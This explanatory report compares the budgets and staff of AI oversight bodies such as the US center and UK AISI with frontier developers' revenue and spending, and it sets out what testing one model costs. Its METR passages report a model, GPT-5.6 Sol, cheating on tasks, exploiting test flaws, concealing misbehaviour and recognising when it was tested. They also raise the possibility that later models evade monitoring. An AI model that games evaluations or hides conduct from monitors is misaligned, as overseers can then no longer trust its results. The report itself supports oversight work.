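# Budgets and Staffing of AI Safety Regulators Compared with the Industry They Oversee

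## Oversight bodies, frontier developers and how their resources are compared

Several governments now run public offices that test, supervise or regulate the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence. These offices are small compared with the companies. The US office that tests new AI models gets $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). People disagree about whether a gap this large makes oversight weak, and loosely labelled figures make the disagreement harder to settle. For example, a government "budget" may be money not yet provided, and a company's "annual revenue" may be one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

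A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, each of which can write software, summarize a contract and operate a web browser. These developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, as well as Meta and SpaceX, through the developer xAI. Lawmakers use the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy for its capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

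On the public side, an oversight body is any office that tests, supervises or regulates these developers, whether or not it has legal powers. A testing institute evaluates models but cannot compel access to them or block a release. A regulator can demand information, order changes or fine a company. The main bodies are these:

- The US center is the Commerce Department's testing institute. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) in 2026. It has no power to compel a developer to hand over a model.
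- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a testing institute inside the British science and technology ministry and also depends on developers' consent.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
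- In California, developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.
- New York's RAISE Act places an AI office inside the state's financial regulator and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

A testing institute that wants to examine an AI model before release has to ask the developer for access, whereas the US car-safety regulator can buy its test cars from a dealer. AP describes how that regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Under President Biden, AP notes, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new Commerce Department division. In September 2026 President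 Trump asked them for further "self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Private evaluation firms also test models for the developers, but a developer can limit what such a firm sees or stop using it.

### What an oversight body does in a year

Testing is the work the public hears about most. Staff test whether a model, before or after its release, can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Much of their effort goes into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. Newer systems take more work to test because they act over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the final booking was correct. Because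 an agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, a person or another program has to review the whole record.

An oversight body may spend as much time on work that involves no model. It writes standards, including agreed test methods, guidance on securing models against theft, and common definitions of an incident. Where the law obliges developers to publish safety plans or report accidents, officials have to read the submissions and identify what is missing. An office may also investigate after something goes wrong. A regulator can require documents and answers for an investigation, while a testing institute can only request them.

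It helps to know an office's duties before comparing its budget with another's, because the same $10 million can pay for different work. An institute that only does testing can spend nearly all of it on testers and the computing they use. A regulator with the same budget also has to pay lawyers, case handlers and the staff who process company filings.

### How governments count money and staff

A figure for US public funding in a news report may come from any of several stages in the budget process. Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which is not binding. Congress may pass an authorization, a law that permits spending up to some amount. Only an appropriation provides the money, usually for a single fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Appropriations can be much smaller than authorizations. For fiscal 2024, Congress had authorized nearly $16 billion for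 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, but it appropriated about $9 billion.

A small office rarely has its own appropriation. Congress funds the parent agency and indicates, often in text accompanying the law, how much it wants the office to have. The agency's managers may then add money from other accounts, lend staff or provide computing that never appears under the office's name. The official figure can therefore understate the office's resources, or overstate them by including money that the parent has promised but not yet released.

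The British Treasury gives departments multi-year settlements, each a single sum covering several years. This helps an office that wants to hire people on long contracts, but it can mislead anyone comparing countries. Mint reports that UK AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The two figures are consistent if the £240 million covers between three and four years. Comparing that sum with the US center's annual $10 million would overstate the difference nearly fourfold. AP compares annual budgets and finds that the US center's is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

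Staff numbers also need careful comparison. Governments usually count in full-time equivalents, so two people on half-time contracts count as one. The count may cover all the posts an office is allowed to fill or only those it has filled, and the two figures can differ widely in a new office that hires slowly. It may leave out contractors and people on loan from universities or other agencies. For testing, the most important figure is the number of technical staff who can build an evaluation, run it and interpret the result. An office of 100 people with 30 engineers has less testing capacity than an office of 60 with 45.

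### What the developers earn, spend and pay

AI companies often quote their revenue as a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) explains that the calculation typically multiplies a single month's sales by twelve, and that critics find it imprecise or even misleading. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is well above what it has earned in any actual year. If growth then stalls, the company needs another twelve months to earn that amount.

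OpenAI's reported revenue in the autumn of 2026 is a good example. On September 29, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. The difference was mostly a matter of accounting, according to an anonymous source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The higher figure was meant to let investors compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon. OpenAI normally leaves those sales out. The lower figure is better for comparing resources, because money that a partner keeps never becomes available to OpenAI.

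OpenAI's revenue run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. One of them said this was about 20% below the company's internal forecast. OpenAI told investors to expect less than that in revenue for 2026 as a whole, $35 billion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. All the dollar figures here come from leaks. On the record, OpenAI told the newspaper only that its run rate grew by more than 70% over the third quarter.

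Anthropic's numbers are firmer, because the company had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic passes California's $500 million threshold in less than three days. The figures for its run rate come from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that it crossed $65 billion in July and would reach $100 billion by the end of the year. The July figure is plausible, since four times the third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. The $100 billion forecast is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to around 47% in the third.

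The two companies' revenues are still not fully comparable. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue last year. On that mix, deducting the partners' share would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%. That difference could matter when ranking the two developers, but it is too small to affect a comparison with a public office thousands of times smaller.

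Revenue also understates what a developer can spend. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Adding this to the forecast revenue suggests that the company will spend about $80 billion over the year, though this is a rough estimate because revenue is not the same as cash received. Anthropic runs much closer to break-even. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a return to an operating loss, which Financial Express puts at $567 million. Anthropic still has a large reserve. Its prospectus, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June.

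Most of this money goes on computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), and the company has committed to nearly $900 billion more in contracts that run as far as 2045. The quarterly figure presumably covers answering customers' requests as well as training new models, so it probably overstates what Anthropic spends on research.

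The data centers themselves belong largely to a few technology companies, whose capital spending is the biggest number in the whole comparison. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own guidance for 2026 as of late October:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
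| Total | $720–740 billion |

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that the Financial Times reached a similar total, up to $740 billion, and that most of the quarter's spending went on chips and server sites. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies. The fifth is probably SpaceX, since Finance.ua puts its planned investment for the year at $88.1 billion, about the difference between the two totals. Adding these sums to the developers' own spending would count some money twice, because when Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, it is paying to use buildings and chips already in Amazon's capital budget. The totals also cover more than frontier development, because the same data centers serve banks, shops and every other cloud customer.

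Published headcounts are scarcer. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% in a year, which implies a little under 2,000 the September before. The total includes all staff, from researchers to salespeople. OpenAI submitted its own filing confidentially in June, so no comparable document is public. Google and Microsoft each employ more than 100,000 people, but only a small share of them train models.

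The number of people in these companies who work on safety is even harder to establish. Developers do not routinely publish the size of their safety teams, and it is unclear which jobs count as safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, an analyst who looks for fraud and a researcher who studies deception in models could all be counted or all be left out. If one in twenty of Anthropic's employees tested models for dangerous behavior, that would be about 265 people, but this share is an assumption used to give a sense of scale, not an estimate.

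Pay for senior researchers is only partly public. California law requires employers to include a salary range in job advertisements, but the range leaves out shares, which can be worth more than the salary. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which a Meta executive disputed. One such bonus would have equaled ten years of the US center's budget. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the public offering, though that is a return on ownership and little guide to what the company pays an ordinary senior scientist. The general pay scale for US civil servants, by contrast, stops a little below $200,000 a year.

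### One budget, several denominators

Comparisons usually divide a public budget by a company's revenue. At the September figure of $70 billion, OpenAI would take in about $8 million an hour, so the US center's $10 million budget equals roughly 75 minutes of revenue. At the corrected figure of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $5.7 million an hour, and the budget equals 105 minutes. At the revenue OpenAI expects to book in 2026, the budget equals two and a half hours. The result doubles from the first calculation to the last, although the center's budget is the same in all three.

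| What the $10 million is set against | Amount per year | Share | Time to reach $10 million | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI run rate, as first reported | $70 billion | 0.014% | 75 minutes | Mills |
| OpenAI run rate, corrected | $50 billion | 0.020% | 105 minutes | Reuters |
| OpenAI forecast revenue for 2026 | $35 billion | 0.029% | 2 hours 30 minutes | Exame |
| Anthropic revenue, 12 months to September | $35 billion | 0.029% | 2 hours 30 minutes | thezvi |
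| Anthropic computing bill, third quarter times four | $40 billion | 0.025% | 2 hours 11 minutes | Asianet Newsable |
| Capital spending of four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 0.0014% | 7 minutes | Fitzgerald |

Capital spending shows the largest gap but is the least suitable measure, since it reflects data center construction. Revenue is better documented but reflects how well a product sells. Research spending would come closer to what an oversight body examines, because research produces the new models. Anthropic's computing bill is only an upper-end proxy for the computing part of that spending.

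The gap between oversight bodies and developers looks much smaller when measured in people than in money. Anthropic's revenue alone is 3,500 times the US center's budget. Anthropic earned about $6.6 million per employee over the past twelve months, so the center's entire budget equals the revenue from one and a half employees. But oversight bodies have staffs of tens or hundreds, and if a developer had a few hundred people testing for danger, its testing staff would be perhaps two to ten times as large as theirs. Comparing testing staffs gives a much better indication of who can examine a model more thoroughly, but developers publish the least information about them.

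A regulator's budget can also be compared with the number of models it might test. thezvi, discussing Anthropic's recent business, mentions four versions of its Opus model (4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5) and another model named Fable. If all frontier developers together release 20 models a year that deserve a government test, the US center's budget comes to $500,000 a model, provided that it spends nothing on other work, such as writing standards. With 40 releases, it comes to $250,000. Comparing these sums with the cost of a thorough evaluation would show whether the budget is enough, whereas expressing the budget as minutes of a company's sales would not.

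A regulator does not need to match a company's spending to check its work. An accounting firm audits a large company for a tiny part of that company's revenue, and the cost of crash-testing a car does not depend on how many the maker sells. This applies even more to software, because a developer can sell the same model to ten times as many customers without giving testers a second model to examine. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue rose about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, so a constant $10 million budget would have fallen from roughly 0.4% of that revenue to 0.03%. Testing became harder over that year, with more releases and more capable models, but there is no reason to think it became thirteen times harder.

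The ratio also changes little with the regulator's budget, the one thing a legislature controls. If Congress doubled the US center's $10 million budget, the center could pay for twice the staff, but its share of OpenAI's run rate would rise only from 0.02% to 0.04%, and anyone who found the first figure absurd would find the second absurd too. Even at eight times its present size, about the British level, the center's budget would equal only 14 hours of OpenAI's revenue.

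A regulator's legal power does not depend on its budget either. Under the AI Act's 3% ceiling on fines for developers of general-purpose models, the Commission, with a comparatively tiny staff, could fine a company with Anthropic's revenue of the past year up to about $1 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. A well-funded office with no right of access to an unreleased model may learn less about it than a poorer office that can demand access.

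Developers' wealth still matters because oversight bodies buy skilled labor and computing in the same markets, where the companies' spending raises prices. A ministry that offers $190,000 to an engineer who could earn several times as much at a developer has to rely on public spirit, interesting work or a short stay. A developer that gives testers free use of its model removes much of their computing cost, but also gains some say over how many attempts they get. In a legal dispute, a company can hire more lawyers than the office that fined it and keep the case going for years. In each case, the useful figure is the price of what the office needs, whether an engineer's salary, a month of computing or the cost of defending a decision in court.

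## What testing one frontier model takes in people, computing and time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is one of the few step-by-step public accounts of testing a model before its developer makes it widely available. METR is a private nonprofit that tests frontier models, sometimes in partnership with their developers. Its main measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks, although the computing could in theory be done in about a day. The measurement covers mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A government office also looks for biological risks, which takes different tests and staff.

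### Getting access to the model

The developer normally keeps an unreleased model on its own servers and gives testers remote access, so the work starts with an agreement on terms. The US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Hiring more testers does little to speed up this step, which depends on lawyers and the developer's willingness. A standing agreement helps more because the office can settle the terms before a model is ready to test.

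What testers can learn depends largely on the access a developer gives them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered. Testers need the version without safeguards to find out, because someone may later get around the safeguards. Developers also give the US center versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The article reports that the center has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

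Reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working out an answer, help reviewers see how the model reached a result and whether it recognized that it was being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often recognized this.

Early notice of a release also depends on the developer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government before the launch. An office that learns of a release two months ahead can reserve computing time and arrange for a virologist, but one that gets only a few days' notice can do neither, whatever its budget.

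Some questions require more access than an ordinary pre-release test provides. OpenAI's own monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehavior, and METR was somewhat reassured that the behavior was visible. If a later model showed much less of it, training might have removed the behavior or only made the model better at evading the monitoring. METR argues that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

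### Building tasks that are hard enough

Testers need tasks that a model might fail, and these are running short. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others, many of which had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways for a model to get credit without doing the work. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that update, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. Since May, METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

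Long tasks are expensive partly because evaluators have to measure how long they take a human. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the same tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's original 2025 paper put the cost of these human baselines at more than $150,000, with further spending on infrastructure and bounties. The team therefore made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Halving the error bars takes about four times as many tasks, because they shrink with the square root of the number of tasks.

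Of the 31 long tasks in the January collection, only five have measured human times, and the other 26 rely on estimates. The Decoder reports that METR used $150 an hour for expert labor in another study. At that rate, measuring human times for the 26 tasks with three eight-hour attempts at each would cost about $94,000. The actual cost would be higher, since many of the tasks take longer than eight hours and failed attempts cost money too. Human baselines in mathematics cost a similar amount. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to Epoch AI, a research organization that runs AI benchmarks, for further testing of models and a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of its problems.

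More staff and money speed up this step, because ten contractors can attempt ten tasks at once. But a task that takes an expert 40 hours still takes a full working week to baseline, and the testers then have to find and fix the task's errors. An office that starts writing tasks when a model arrives will probably finish after the release, so it has to build them in advance and pay for that work in months when it has nothing to test.

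### Elicitation and the price of repeated attempts

Once the tasks are ready, testers try to get the model to perform at its best. METR first runs a new model on a small practice set to choose the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The choice of scaffold can change the result. When METR switched from its own software to Inspect, which UK AISI developed, the measured horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both changes are well within the margins of error, although a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did score better on the old software.

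The spending limit on each attempt can matter more than the software. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. Its run cost roughly $20,000, of which $465 went to the two successful attempts and the rest to failed ones.

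Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems. Each successful attempt at these three cost at least $363, so the original limit of $300 an attempt would have stopped them all. Total spending came to over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the official run. By October 29, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, with or without AI. For an office that tests for dangerous abilities, a failure at $300 an attempt is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

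Many tests have much smaller budgets. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 machine-learning challenges. Each would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labor, but a model's run costs at most a few dollars. He does not blame the benchmark's author, because running many attempts at many tasks quickly becomes expensive. A larger computing budget and skilled engineers help with elicitation, but only up to a point. Testers have to see why one set-up failed before they choose the next, so doubling the team does not halve the time.

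The full set of runs is the easiest part to speed up with more computing, because the attempts can run side by side. METR launches six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure or a task breaks. Even with unlimited computing, a single attempt lasts as long as the model takes to work through the task, which was 15 or 16 hours for Astra's two official solutions.

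*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the cost of such runs changes over time, using past prices and records of how much text models processed on three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best available model, which an office testing frontier models has to pay, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and generate far more text before they answer.

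The range is wide because only a handful of models set a new record on each benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the average cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, stayed roughly flat, although runs with some models cost thousands of dollars. At the low growth rate, a run that costs $20,000 this year would cost $60,000 next year, and at the high rate it would cost $360,000. Running that single test on 20 models would then take $1.2 million or $7.2 million of the US center's $10 million.

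Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that among tasks models completed, the cost of the model's work relative to a human's did not rise with the length of the task. That suggests the cost of testing grows only in proportion to the length of the test. But Redwood notes that models probably succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap, and a tester also has to pay for the failures. In the study for which METR priced expert labor at $150 an hour, six models worked on one long programming task with a budget of up to $10,000 each, The Decoder reports.

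Some testers pay little of these costs. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens, the units of text developers use to bill for computing.

### Reading the transcripts

After the runs, reviewers check how the model got its score. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the model ran out of budget. Adding reviewers speeds up this work because it is easy to divide, and software can narrow down what they have to read.

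The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on these reviewers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up, for instance by exploiting flaws in the test environment. The estimated time horizon depended on what the reviewers did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
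| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Rerunning the same tasks would not have helped much, because the doubt was about which successes to count. METR judged from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

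### Expert review and trials with people

Experts in the subject often have to judge whether an answer is right and whether it matters. Epoch AI avoided most of this judging by accepting only proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. This moves work from the reviewers to the model, and it can add a lot of work. After an OpenAI model resolved one Erdős conjecture in an 18-page proof, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. No similar checker exists for advice on growing a virus, so a biologist has to read it. The office could finish the reading sooner if it found more biologists.

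Even an expert reader cannot say whether a beginner could put the advice into practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

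The models made no measurable difference to the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and usually got further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

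A trial like this mainly takes people's time. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, paying them would cost about $450,000, nearly 5% of the US center's annual budget, not counting laboratory space, materials or staff. More money would pay for more participants, which would make the answer clearer but not faster to get, because cells take days to grow and beginners need time to learn from failed attempts. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer trials.

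Participants got access to newer models during the trial, on August 7 and August 18, so the results do not describe any one model. The paper came out on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session, which is far too late to help decide on a particular release. The trial is more useful as a check on the quick tests, because the same generation of models scored very well on written biology benchmarks yet gave beginners little help in finishing the work. An office could run such trials on models already on the market and use the results to interpret the scores of new ones.

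### Reporting before the release

Test findings are most useful while the developer can still act on them. If a test reveals a serious problem, the developer may have to retrain the model or add a safeguard, and the testers then have to repeat part of their work. Hiring more testers cannot shorten the time the developer needs to make these changes, so the testers need to finish well before the planned launch.

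Confidentiality terms can add another round of review. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication because it drew on sensitive information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

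### How many testers a deadline requires

A simple formula links the work to the deadline:

testers needed at once = person-weeks of work per model ÷ weeks available

Suppose an office tests each model in four risk areas and each area takes 30 person-weeks, or 120 in all. These figures are invented because the published accounts give calendar time and computing costs but not staff hours. The office would need 9.3 testers to finish in 90 days (12.9 weeks), the length of the US review window before the government cut it to 30 days. To do the same work in 30 days (4.3 weeks), it would need 28 testers at once, three times as many.

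The table extends the example, rounding up to whole people. It assumes that testers can move freely between models.

| Case, at 120 person-weeks per model | 90-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 testers | 28 testers |
| Two models, the second arriving two weeks after the first | 17 | 39 |
| Two models arriving on the same day | 19 | 56 |
| One model, with two weeks taken up by set-up and reporting | 12 | 53 |

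The last row is probably the most realistic for a single model. If setting up access and writing the report take two weeks whatever the deadline, a 90-day deadline leaves 76 days for testing, counting weekends, and a 30-day deadline leaves 16. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 would then require almost five times as many testers, rather than three times as many.

Adding staff does not shorten work that cannot be split among them, so an office of any size could not fit eight weeks of laboratory sessions into 30 days. The sessions would fit into 90 days only if the office had already recruited and trained the participants and obtained ethics approval, and could then analyze the results in about a month.

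Over a year, the deadline matters less than the total amount of work. Testing twenty models at 120 person-weeks each would take 2,400 person-weeks, or about 52 testers working 46 weeks a year. At an assumed $200,000 per tester, including overheads, they would cost $10.4 million, slightly more than the US center's entire budget. These 52 testers would still be too few if two models arrived on the same day with a 30-day window. The office could not hire extra testers for just that month, since new recruits need time to learn the tests. It would have to employ them all year and give them other work between releases, such as building test tasks.

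If it cannot do that, the office can try to reduce the work per model. METR did this in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already evaluated GPT-5, so it treated the new model as a low-risk incremental improvement with no important changes to its design or training. This approach also depends on access, because an outside tester can hardly establish that without information from the developer. The remaining option is to leave some models out. Citing limited capacity, METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it has published no time horizon.

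## The US testing center: budget, staff and leadership since 2023

The Commerce Department founded the US center in November 2023. The center has since had three names and lost three directors, while its annual appropriation has stayed at $10 million. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has almost no regulatory power. The small budget limits how many people the center can hire and how much it can test. However, several of its worst problems in 2026 came from decisions higher up in the administration, and a larger budget would not have prevented them.

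### From "AI safety" to "super intelligence"

Under President Biden, the office was called the US AI Safety Institute and aimed to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials said dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards.

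The center continued its testing, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and its main advocate in Congress, said it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. But it also took on work that has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center. Two are about security: supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The other three are spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China.

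The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses national security testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are only examples, so the statement does not rule out tests for other dangers, such as a model that evades its developer's control. The small center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both tests the developers' products and defends their interests abroad.

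The second renaming changed much less. President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports, and government offices followed. NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, 2026, the day after Trump and six technology companies signed their voluntary safety accord. The center became CAISSI around the same time. Its earlier page, NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, opens with the same mission and first duty as the new page, word for word except for "AI" in place of "SI".

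### The budget, year by year

The founding fell in fiscal 2024 and the latest renaming at the turn of fiscal 2027.

| Fiscal year | Money | Leadership and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million appropriated | Elizabeth Kelly becomes the first director in February 2024 |
| 2025 | $10 million appropriated | Kelly leaves in February 2025 |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million appropriated, plus about $5 million from a loan | Two directors go between April and July; staff less than a third of UK AISI's |
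| 2027 | $28 million requested | An acting director; three senior officials due to report to the White House |

The center received a $10 million appropriation in each of the three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Other figures differ, mostly because of what each one includes.

The explanatory statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 law directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million goes through the center, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The $10 million is therefore a maximum, and NIST could have given the center less without going against the instruction. In an April 2026 letter asking House appropriators for more money, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other groups, companies and universities left out this qualification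 and described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center (text in ARI 2026).

NIST's own figure is slightly higher. In a budget presentation on June 16, NIST (2026) proposed to expand the center "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M". NIST does not explain the extra $1 million in the slides, and it may have added the money from its other accounts. The figure suggests that the center got its full $10 million.

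Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the highest figure for fiscal 2026, about $15 million. This includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects, because the center receives the loan over two years. The figure is the best estimate of what the center could spend in the year, but a poor guide to how many permanent staff it can afford, since the loan runs out and agencies generally have to repay at least part of the money they get from the fund.

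The choice between $10 million and $15 million for the center's budget also explains why two comparisons with Britain look inconsistent. AP puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding. At recent exchange rates, UK AISI's £66 million a year is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million.

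### What happened to the fiscal 2027 request

The administration's request would raise the center's budget by $17 million, to about two and a half times its current level. NIST planned to spend the money on testing commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyzing Chinese models, and promoting American AI abroad. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about $115 million.

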